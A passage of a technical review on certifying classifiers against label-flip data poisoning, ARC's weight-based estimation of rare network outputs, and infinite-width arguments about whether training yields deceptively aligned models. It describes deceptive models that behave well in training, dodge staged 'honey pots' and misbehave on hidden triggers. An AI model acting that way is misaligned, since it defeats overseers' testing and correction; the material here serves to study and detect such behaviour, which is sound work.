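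LabelCert removes the inner problem in two steps. The SVM's training problem is convex, so a known set of equations and inequalities holds exactly when the α_i solve it. Sabanayagam and colleagues add these conditions as constraints on the attacker's problem. Because each label has only two possible values, they can then rewrite every product of variables in linear form without approximation. Standard software can solve the resulting mixed-integer linear program. A positive prediction is certified if its lowest possible score under any permitted attack is still above zero.

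Gosch and colleagues had used the same approach against attackers who change the training inputs. Inputs vary continuously, so their products with the α_i have no exact linear form. The method bounds these products instead, which makes its certificates incomplete. Compared with simulated attacks, the certificates were tight for small changes and looser for large ones.

### LabelCert on small graphs

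Computing an exact certificate can take a long time, because the program has three yes-or-no variables per training label and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with their number. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and often learn from very few labels. In the two-class version of the citation dataset Cora-ML, they used 20 labels, so an attacker who controls 5% of them can flip one.

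They computed two kinds of certificate. Under the sample-wise certificate, the attacker can choose a different set of flips for each test prediction. Under the collective certificate, the attacker must use one set for the whole test set, which is more realistic because a developer usually trains a model once. The table gives the share of 50 test predictions that the collective certificate guarantees on two-class Cora-ML. The simplified graph network has no nonlinearity, and the plain network ignores the links between papers.

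| Infinitely wide model | One flip | Two flips | Three flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph convolutional network | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Simplified graph network | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Plain network | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

With four flips, the sample-wise certificate guaranteed no predictions for any of the graph networks, while the collective certificate still guaranteed over 40% of predictions for those that Sabanayagam and colleagues plotted. A safety claim based on such a certificate has to specify whether it is sample-wise or collective.

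*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts LabelCert's practical limit at 20 to 40 labels in total. On the same dataset, when the attacker controlled 5% of the labels, the paper's own method, which partitions the labels, certified 66.5% of test nodes as correct and robust, while LabelCert certified 68.7%. When the attacker controlled 10%, the figures were 36.2% and 32.6%. A rival method can certify more nodes than an exact certificate because the exact certificate applies to one particular model, and a different model may be more robust.

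### When training becomes a weighted vote

Mohgaonkar and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for image datasets. Their method, ScaLabelCert, uses a small value of C. An SVM raises α_i for as long as example i scores below 1 on its own side. If C is so small that no training example can score above 1 under any labelling, every α_i rises to its cap. All the weights then equal C whatever the labels are, and the score becomes

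score(t) = C Σ_i y_i K(t, x_i)

The score is a sum of the training labels, each weighted in proportion to its example's similarity to the test input. Flipping a label changes the score by twice that example's contribution, so the worst attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. To find how many flips it takes to change the score's sign, the computer only has to sort the contributions and count.

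Suppose five training examples contribute 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.20 to the score of the predicted class. The total is 0.65. Flipping the first label lowers it to 0.05, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.45. The certified radius is therefore 1.

The same procedure works for kernel regression, because its predictions are also weighted sums of the labels, and the weights don't depend on the labels. In the earlier two-point example, the prediction was 0.67 y₁ + 0.27 y₂. If both labels are +1, it equals 0.94, and flipping the first label changes it to −0.40, so the radius is zero. For problems with more than two classes, ScaLabelCert computes one score per class and finds the fewest flips that raise another class's score above that of the predicted class. The result is still exact for a single model.

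### Ensembles and the CIFAR-10 result

The usual way to certify larger models against label flips is partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2021. A developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. A flipped label can affect only the classifier whose part contains it. The standard certificate makes the worst-case assumption that a single flip can change that classifier's vote to any class the attacker chooses.

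This assumption is often too pessimistic. Suppose ten classifiers cast eight votes for "cat", one for "dog" and one for "frog". An attacker has to change at least four votes to make "dog" win, so the standard certificate guarantees the result against three flips. If changing any one vote took 40 flips, the attacker would need at least 160, so the result would be safe against 159.

EnsembleCert, the second method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, does this calculation in general. It uses ScaLabelCert's count of the flips needed to switch each classifier to each class, and finds the combination that changes the outcome of the vote with the fewest total flips.

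On CIFAR-10, they report the median certified robustness, which is the number of flips that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand. EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000, so it certified about 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the classifiers. With 1,000 partitions, knowledge of the individual classifiers no longer helped, so the standard certificate also gives 173. The difference was larger on MNIST, where the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

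The advantage of few partitions depends on how strongly the classifiers are regularised. These results use kernel regression with strong regularisation, a penalty that limits the influence of any single label. With a very weak penalty on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions, as the older view predicts. Splitting the data strengthens the certificates for fragile classifiers but weakens them for robust ones. A single SVM trained on all 50,000 images certified some predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's evaluation certified none beyond 500.

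### The CIFAR-10 network is linear

Mohgaonkar and colleagues first pass each image through SimCLR, an existing network that learned its features without labels. The network behind these results takes those features as input instead of the raw image. It is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity.

For such a network, the kernel formula from the two-layer case simplifies a great deal. With σ(z) = z, the first term averages (w_j · x)(w_j · x′) over the neurons and the second averages a_j² (x · x′). For standard Gaussian weights and no biases, both converge to x · x′, so

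K(x, x′) = 2 (x · x′)

Kernel regression with this kernel is regularised linear regression on the SimCLR features. The infinite width adds only a constant factor. A developer could train the linear classifier directly and get the same kind of certificate, without assuming anything about how close a finite network is to its limit.

This makes the guarantee more useful in one respect, because it can apply to a real system, but it covers only the last, linear step. SimCLR learns the features before any labels are used, and the certificate takes them as given. An attacker who could tamper with the images as well as the labels might change the features. The result is therefore weak evidence that anyone can certify a network that learns its features from labelled data.

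Deploying the kernel machine is an option in the nonlinear case too. ScaLabelCert applies to any kernel, and its guarantee for the kernel machine is deterministic. However, kernel regression on a full image dataset takes a lot of computing time because it needs the kernel values between all pairs of training images. Kernel predictors also tend to be less accurate than trained networks on harder images.

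### From infinite to finite width

All three papers rely on the bound on the gap between the network and the kernel machine to extend their certificates to finite networks. The bound is of order (ln w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. It holds with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(w)), where Ω(w) is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to w.

In the five-label example, the worst score after one flip was 0.05, so the certificate transfers to a finite network only if the gap is below 0.05. Whether the bound guarantees a gap that small depends heavily on its unknown constant, as the table shows.

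| Unknown constant | Bound at width 1,024 | Width at which the bound falls below 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | About 75 |
| 1 | 0.22 | About 46,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 | About 10 million |
| 100 | 22 | About 1.8 billion |

With a constant of 1, a network of width 1,024 has no guarantee against even one flip, although the infinite-width network does. The true gap between the two networks may be much smaller than the bound, but the proof does not establish that.

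Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can't currently be computed and call the constants an open question. Their appendix also gives a different rate, (ln w)/w, which would be only 0.007 at width 1,024. But this version of the bound includes the factor R^(3L+1), where R is how far the weights move in training and L is the depth. For R = 5, the factor is 625 with one layer and about 78,000 with two. The derivation also assumes a smooth nonlinearity, so it doesn't cover ReLU, which most of their tested networks use.

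The failure probability also contains a hidden constant. At width w = 1,024, a failure probability of exp(−0.01w) is about 0.004%, but one of exp(−0.0001w) is about 90%, which makes the guarantee worthless.

An exact certificate can also leave little room for the gap between the finite and infinite networks' scores. At the certified radius, one more flip would bring the infinite network's score to zero or change its sign, so the score is at most twice the next label's contribution. When thousands of labels each contribute a little, that score is nearly zero and almost any gap can overturn the prediction, so a finite network needs a smaller radius. Suppose 1,000 labels each contribute 0.001, with 800 in favour of the prediction and 200 against. The score starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.002 per flip, so the infinite network withstands 299 flips. If a proof limited the gap to 0.22, the finite network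 would still withstand 189. A bound on the gap with a known constant would therefore be useful even if the constant were fairly large.

The finite network also has to stay close to the kernel machine after training on every possible poisoned dataset, because the certificate compares the kernel machine's scores across all the label sets the attacker could choose. There are 21 such datasets with 20 labels and one flip, and more than 10⁸⁰⁰ with 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 219 flips to any of the other nine classes. A bound that holds with high probability for one fixed dataset may not hold for all of these, and the attacker can look for one where it fails.

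This problem may be avoidable for label flips. The derivation in the appendix bounds how sharply the network can curve within a distance R of its initial weights, and the bound depends on the inputs but not on the labels. One favourable draw of the initial weights could therefore cover every label set, if training never moves the weights further than R on any of them. Sabanayagam and colleagues assume such an R without deriving it. They also describe their certificates as guarantees about the population of networks across random initialisations, but a developer deploys a single network.

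Experiments could partly make up for the missing constants, but these papers don't test their NTK certificates on trained finite networks. Gosch et al. and Sabanayagam et al. state that all their results concern the infinite-width limit. Mohgaonkar et al. include finite networks but certify them with a different method.

The calculation also identifies the most damaging labels, so a researcher could test the certificate by flipping them, retraining a finite network and checking whether the prediction changes within the certified radius. One change would refute the certificate for that network. Passing the test would be encouraging but would not prove the guarantee, because the labels that most harm the kernel machine may not be the ones that most harm the network.

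### Certificates for the finite network itself

Two other approaches need no infinite limit. One is the standard certificate for partition aggregation. It treats each classifier as a black box, so it holds for finite networks of any width, as long as each network's training does not depend on labels outside its own part. The proof behind the figure of 173 flips therefore also covers ordinary networks, whereas the figure of 219 is exact only for kernel machines.

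The other approach follows the finite network through training. Philip Sosnin and colleagues developed it in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2025). As Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it, at each training step the method computes a region that contains every set of weights the attacker could cause. It then converts the final region into a range for each class's score. The method certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

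The difficulty is that the region grows, as a simplified example with one weight v shows. Suppose each step replaces v with v − 0.1v, and the attacker can shift the starting value within a range of 0.01. The true range shrinks by 10% per step and is about 0.00005 after 50 steps. But if a program bounds v and 0.1v separately, as if they varied independently, its computed range grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps that range is 1.17, which is too wide to be useful. Better methods track more of these dependencies, but they must still overestimate the range.

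Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that Sosnin's bounds become uninformative within a few training iterations, especially with many classes, and that earlier tests covered only small networks. For their comparison on CIFAR-10, they trained a single linear layer on SimCLR features for two epochs. ScaLabelCert certified far more predictions than Sosnin's bounds at every setting they tried. However, they developed ScaLabelCert, and the two models they compared were similar but not identical.

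Loose bounds are also less dangerous than a false assumption that the network is close to the kernel limit. If Sosnin's method overestimates the attacker's power, it fails to certify some safe predictions. The NTK certificate, however, can cover a prediction that an attacker can change if the finite network is further from the limit than its developer believes. For a safety claim about a deployed network, a few valid guarantees are more useful than many that depend on an unknown constant.

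Mohgaonkar and colleagues combined the approaches by using Sosnin's bounds for the individual classifiers in EnsembleCert. Certified accuracy was substantially higher than with the standard certificate, but the method required so much computation that they ran it only on CIFAR-10 with a few partitions, again with linear networks.

### Attacks on test inputs

An attacker may also leave the training data alone and alter test inputs, the case that Hou and colleagues analyse for regression. They measure the adversarial risk,

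E[ max (f̂(x′) − f*(x))² ]

where f̂ is the trained predictor, f* is the true function, and the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a distance r of x. The average E is over training sets and test inputs x. The attacker's move is thus a worst case, but the risk is still an average over inputs, so a bound on it is not a certificate for any particular prediction.

Their positive theorem gives the best possible rate, which the kernel predictor attains if training stops early. For n training points in d dimensions and a true function with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the risk is at most of order

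n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r^(2 min(1, s))

The first term shrinks with more data, but the second remains because the true function varies over the inputs the attacker can reach. The right stopping time is n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), which for d = 10 and s = 6 is the square root of n. A developer rarely knows s, so would have to estimate when to stop.

The negative theorem concerns the function that full training produces in the kernel limit. Among all functions that fit every noisy label exactly, it has the smallest norm. This function's risk is at least a constant times ln(n r^d), where n r^d is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. The same lower bound already holds once the training time exceeds n^(1+6/d).

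Both theorems keep the dimension d fixed while the amount of data grows, which limits what they imply for images or text. With r = 0.05 and one input dimension, 1,000 training points give n r^d = 50. With ten dimensions, r^d is about 10⁻¹³, so the lower bound is positive only with more than 10¹³ training points. The positive theorem requires s > d/2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the true function would need more than 1,536 derivatives. Hou and colleagues leave the high-dimensional case open.

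In their experiments with the exact kernel predictor, the risk under attack first fell and then rose on all three datasets. It rose drastically on the one-dimensional data, but levelled off at a high value on five-dimensional synthetic data and on medical data with ten variables. A defence that combines predictions at many randomly shifted copies of the input kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other two datasets.

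For finite networks, the positive theorem relies on the closeness bound that shrinks with roughly the twelfth root of the width. The bound holds for all inputs in a bounded region and at all training times, as a worst-case argument requires. But with every constant set to 1, the bound for width m is m^(−1/12) √(ln m), which is 1.3 at a width of 100,000 and drops below 0.05 only at about 2 × 10²⁶. The 100,000-unit network in the paper's experiment learned from only ten one-dimensional data points.

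## Estimating rare outputs of wide networks from their weights

The NTK certificates replace a trained network with its infinite-width limit, whereas the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses large-width theory to analyse a particular finite network from its weights. Signals in wide layers are nearly Gaussian, so ARC's algorithms start from a Gaussian approximation and use the weights to calculate corrections. ARC aims to predict the network's average behaviour, or the probability of a rare output, without running the network, and more accurately than random sampling with the same amount of computation.

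ARC's Gaussian description keeps the weights fixed and lets the input vary, so its estimates concern a specific network rather than a population of networks. The NNGP instead describes how the output for a fixed input varies over random weights.

### Behaviour that samples may never show

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training but has aims that would lead it to behave badly later. Tests may never include the conditions that would trigger the bad behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* adds that a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", situations that testers stage to tempt it into misbehaving.

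*ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) describes how estimates from weights could help train a model to avoid catastrophic outputs. A developer builds a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. One optimiser searches for input distributions that make catastrophic outputs likely, while another trains the model to make them unlikely. Both need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic output, and sampling is far too slow when that probability is tiny. Some triggers can't be sampled at all. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored.

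Knowing a network's structure can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case, but about a million runs are enough to see each condition on its own. However, if only the first two conditions are independent and the third holds whenever they both do, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher. A model with a hidden trigger could have this kind of dependence.

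The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that good estimates of this kind for frontier models should reveal deceptive alignment during training, even if the model looks harmless on every training input. Developers could then train the model directly to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous event, which ARC calls mechanistic training. Ordinary training may never sample such an event if it is very rare, so the model might not learn to avoid it.

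### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method so far is cumulant propagation, which carries a summary of the signals' distribution from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is, including joint effects among three units. All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

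Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the task is to find the average of each output. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order m:

1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
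2. It multiplies by the layer's weights. This step is exact for the cumulants it tracks, because each new cumulant is a weighted sum of old ones of the same order.
3. It applies the nonlinearity. It first treats each signal as Gaussian, which gives a mean and variance for the unit's output, and then adds corrections from the covariances and higher cumulants. This step is approximate, because the algorithm drops the smaller terms.
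4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, applies the output weights and returns the final means.

A small example shows where the approximation enters. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units that receive 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 5x₁ − 12x₂. These signals are exactly Gaussian with mean 0, and their standard deviations are √(9 + 16) = 5 and √(25 + 144) = 13. The average of a ReLU applied to such a signal is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), or 0.399 times the standard deviation. The two units therefore average 1.995 and 5.187. If the network's output is twice the first unit minus the second, its average is

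2 × 1.995 − 5.187 = −1.197

This calculation is exact and takes a few multiplications. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs would estimate the same average with a typical error of about 0.11.

Now suppose this output passes through a second ReLU. The algorithm needs the output's variance, which depends on the covariance of the two units. Their inputs have a covariance of 15 − 48 = −33. To leading order, each unit's ReLU multiplies the covariance by its average slope, which is ½ here, so the algorithm estimates the units' covariance as −33/4 = −8.25. The true value is −6.89. With m = 2, the algorithm then treats the combined signal as Gaussian and estimates an average of 3.88 after the second ReLU. The exact average is 3.40.

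Both errors shrink in wide layers. A signal that sums hundreds of units is much closer to Gaussian than one that sums two. The covariance between two different units is typically only about 1/√p in a layer of width p, so the leading term is accurate. The leading term alone is not accurate for a unit's variance, which does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues calculate variances separately. When they removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling as networks got wider.

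### Accuracy and running time

With cumulants up to order m, the mean squared error shrinks as 1/p^m, where p is the width. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time of order p²/ε², while the best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order p/ε². Ignoring constants, this is a speed-up by a factor of p, or 256 for a network of width 256, and it applies when ε² is at most of order 1/p². Part of the speed-up comes from storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form. A full table of third-order cumulants has p³ entries, about 17 million at width 256, while the compressed form has about p².

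The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU. They also cover only the squared error averaged over the random draw of weights, so a particular network may be an exception.

The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. With four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. The advantage depended strongly on depth. The best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants were worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method did less well in running time, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to unoptimised code.

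### Tail probabilities

Departures from a Gaussian affect the probabilities of rare outputs much more than they affect averages. Suppose a signal has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1, so its distribution is slightly skewed. To first order, the skew does not change the signal's average after a ReLU, but it raises the probability that the signal exceeds 3 by 44%, from the Gaussian value of 0.00135 to about 0.00194.

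Wu and colleagues tested this case by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the signal exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the signal exceeds 3. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256. The algorithm tracked third-order cumulants, which took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples through the network.

With 5,695 samples, sampling becomes unreliable for events with a probability below about one in 5,695. If the probability is one in a million, the samples would usually contain no cases and give an estimate of zero. About once in 176 attempts they would contain one, and the estimate would be 176 times too high. The root-mean-square error is about 13 times the true probability, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% even for events 100 times rarer than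 one in 5,695, or roughly two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695. One alternative estimated the signal's mean and variance from samples and assumed a Gaussian distribution, which was less accurate because it ignored the third cumulant.

Beyond that point, no method was much better than guessing zero. This may be because later corrections for the signal's lopsidedness become too large to ignore. At a threshold of 3, the next correction from the third cumulant is only 2% as large as the first, but at a threshold of 5 it is about two-thirds as large, so stopping after the first correction is no longer safe. The 30% figure is an average over networks with similar probabilities, so a developer who needs an upper limit on the danger from one network would have to know how far the estimate can fall below the true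 value.

### Depth and the estimation challenge

Each layer adds approximation errors, and later layers can amplify them. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/p)^m for L hidden layers of width p, so the ratio of depth to width matters, as it does in other finite-width corrections. Sampling error, by contrast, does not grow with depth. No method that estimates from the weights has yet matched sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when the width stays fixed and the permitted error goes to zero.

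ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, ran a public contest in 2026 to improve on these methods. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling.

The first main phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods were mostly variations of sampling. For example, in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), skye_nygaard ran each network on a carefully spaced set of inputs chosen in advance and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

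Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, examined why ARC's approach failed in 32-layer networks. The second-order version had about 39 times the error of Henry's own sampling method. The error from a single layer was small when Henry supplied the true means and covariances of the layer's inputs, but chaining 32 layers made it 52 times larger. Resetting the means to their true values after every layer removed nearly all of this increase. Resetting only the covariances increased the final error, because errors in the covariances had been cancelling part of the errors in the means. Making one step more accurate can therefore make the whole estimator less accurate, which makes it hard to certify step by step.

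For the second phase, the organisers widened the networks to 1,024 units and reduced them to 16 layers, which made the depth-to-width ratio eight times smaller. The ranking of the methods reversed. 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that third-order cumulant propagation scored about 200 times better than pure sampling, and this entry ranked only around tenth in September. ARC's original third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so much of the work went into reducing the computation it needed.

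The entry also approximated part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer, which halved the error without extra compute. 504aldo fitted the multipliers to eight random networks and could not explain why the rule works. There is little reason to expect the same multipliers to suit a trained network. The contest scored only averages, so it did not test whether the methods that use less compute can still estimate rare events.

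### From random to trained networks

All these results are for networks with random weights, not the trained networks that matter for safety. ARC compares its plan for handling trained networks to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training.

Training can cause difficulty by making particular high-order cumulants important. Suppose ten units each output +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any nine of them are independent, but the tenth always equals the product of the other nine, so the product of all ten is always +1. An algorithm that ignores joint cumulants above order three would find no connection between different units and estimate the product's average as 0. A random wide network is very unlikely to have such a precise relation, but training could create one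 if doing so reduced the loss.

ARC proposes to give the algorithm "advice" about which high-order terms to track. A second program would update this advice during training. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. No such method yet exists for networks in which all the weights are trained. Eric does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC has a partial solution for that case, in which the advice contains a polynomial description of the network.

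Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. The student learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to average out, while the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic and can accumulate.

The belief behind the programme is the matching sampling principle. In Eric's formulation, every network architecture has an estimator that, for any weights, can use a short explanation of the network's structure to estimate its average output. It must satisfy three requirements:

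- It takes no longer than running the network on N random inputs.
- Its squared error is no worse than that of averaging those N outputs.
- It is "mechanistic", which means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure and doesn't extrapolate from examples.

The last requirement has no formal definition, but Eric gives an example. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits, ignores the last 90, and happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of the first ten. The explanation only has to include the fact that the last 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer, whereas sampling would need about 10,000 runs just to distinguish 49% from 50%.

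An explanation could trivially give a good estimate by stating the average. To prevent this, the full principle adds a second input, the context, and requires good estimates on average over random contexts. For practical use, a program must also be able to find the explanation. Eric therefore proposes a version in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training with similar resources, which would roughly double the total resources needed.

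Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to detect very rare events. With a million samples, sampling typically misestimates a one-in-a-billion probability by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 10⁻⁹, so it would meet the accuracy requirement without detecting the event. Eric expects mechanistic estimators that match sampling everywhere to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit. The safety case depends on that expectation, and the evidence for it so far comes from random networks and similar random problems.

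### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's programme also assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes this assumption precise for random reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It concerns circuits in which no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a probability of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, the expected number of such cases is about 1,024, and if the outputs are independent, the chance of having none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

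The conjecture is that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and accepts or rejects the explanation. For every circuit with the property, the program must accept at least one explanation. For 99% of random circuits, it must reject every explanation. If true, the conjecture suggests that even extremely rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure. If false, circuits with no readable explanation may be common, and AI models may contain them.

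Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They first need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and large-width theory shows when this happens. In a wide ReLU network, two inputs with correlation 0 have signals with correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. If a constant is subtracted from the ReLU so that its average over a standard Gaussian is zero, a correlation of 0.5 instead falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. Dunbar and Aaronson show that, to leading order in one over the width, correlations decay to zero exactly when the activation function has this zero average, as tanh does.

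Their conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and the property that none of the 2^n inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but note that the remaining dependence between outputs may become as small as in random circuits only if the width is exponentially large.

The property also seems too common as stated. An output is all negative with probability 2^(−n), so the expected number of such outputs among 2^n inputs is one. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none. The checker would have to accept an explanation for each of these networks but reject every explanation for 99% of all networks, which is impossible. Requiring only the first half of an output's coordinates to be negative would fix this, because the expected number of cases would then be 2^(n/2)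 and the chance of finding none would be tiny.

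## Infinite-width arguments about which goals a network will learn

In one well-known experiment, a program learned to play a game where it had to collect a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward, so the training data did not determine what the program would do if the coin were elsewhere. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went right. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, sees the same problem in deceptive alignment. An honest model and a deceptively aligned one can behave identically throughout training, so which one a developer gets depends on the inductive bias of training, its tendency to find some functions that fit the data more often than others.

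Infinite-width theory seems to offer a way of calculating this bias:

1. Random initial weights give every function a probability, and the NNGP supplies these probabilities for an infinitely wide network.
2. Simple functions have much higher probabilities than complex ones.
3. Gradient descent finds a function that fits the data about as often as one would by drawing random weights until they happened to fit.
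4. A model with a simple goal computes a simpler function than an otherwise similar model with a complicated goal.

If all four premises hold, training favours simple goals. Hubinger thinks this bias would be bad for safety, because a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas an honest model's goal has to match what its developers want.

### The prior over functions

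Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the function f. For training data S without errors, Bayes' rule removes every function that mislabels an example and rescales the rest:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of the functions that fit. The ratio between two surviving functions never changes. If an honest function starts out 1,000 times as likely as a deceptive one, it stays 1,000 times as likely however much data the developer adds, as long as both fit it.

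The bias in P(f) can be very large. Suppose an infinitely wide ReLU network with two hidden layers labels 100 unrelated inputs by the sign of its output. Any two outputs have a correlation of about 0.5, so each output can be modelled as the sum of two random numbers of the same typical size, one shared by all inputs and one specific to that input. Under this model, every count of positive labels from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the labelling "all positive" has a probability of 1/101. About 10²⁹ labellings have exactly 50 positives, and they share the same 1/101, so each has a probability of about 10⁻³¹.

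But the labelling that alternates between positive and negative down the list is also very easy to describe, and it is as improbable as any jumbled labelling with 50 positives. So the likely functions here are simple, but some simple functions are extremely unlikely. The general theory has the same asymmetry. The Levin bound, a result from computer science, is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f and c does not depend on f. It caps the probability of complex functions without guaranteeing any probability to simple ones.

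In *Scheming AIs*, a report on deceptive alignment, Carlsmith (2023) suspects that the bound has little content. It seems to hold for any distribution over parameters, because a function that is likely under a distribution has a short description if the description can refer to that distribution. Carlsmith gives more weight to experiments in which random networks tended to compute functions that are simple by practical measures.

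### How often training finds each function

The evidence that gradient descent follows the prior comes mainly from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. They repeated this a million times from different random weights, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted all the training images. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of 100 test images. They then compared how often each function appeared with its frequency in a million draws from the NNGP, conditioned on the same training data.

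A few tens of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings made up 90% of the probability, and they were the same ones for the trained networks and the NNGP. The frequency of each labelling typically agreed between the two to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several other optimisers. The agreement was much weaker when they randomised a fifth of the training labels.

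| Training labels | Test images | Average error, NNGP | Average error, trained networks | Share of NNGP draws on functions found by both | Share of training runs on functions found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 100 | 1.61% | 1.88% | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| 20% randomised | 50 | 5.80% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. A function with a high prior probability occupies a large region of weight space, and gradient descent should reach a large region from many starting points. When region sizes differ by many orders of magnitude, this effect outweighs all other influences on training. Random labels shrink the differences in size, so the other influences become noticeable. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) made an earlier theoretical case, which requires gradient noise to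 be constant and equal in all directions. Mingard and colleagues point out that real gradient noise varies with direction.

These results are good evidence for small classification tasks with clean labels. For a safety argument, though, the study's definition of a function is very coarse. It compared labels on 100 ordinary images, although Hubinger describes it as comparing the probabilities of final sets of weights. Two networks can agree on all 100 images and differ on a rare input that triggers bad behaviour. A finer comparison is impractical with this method, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, from a million to a trillion. Even on the 100 images, 2.3% of training runs ended on a labelling that did not appear in a million NNGP draws.

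Training settings also affect error. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser had an average error of 1.13% at a batch size of 32 and 2.67% at a batch size of 512. The NNGP prior does not depend on batch size, so it cannot account for the difference.

### Counting functions and weighing them

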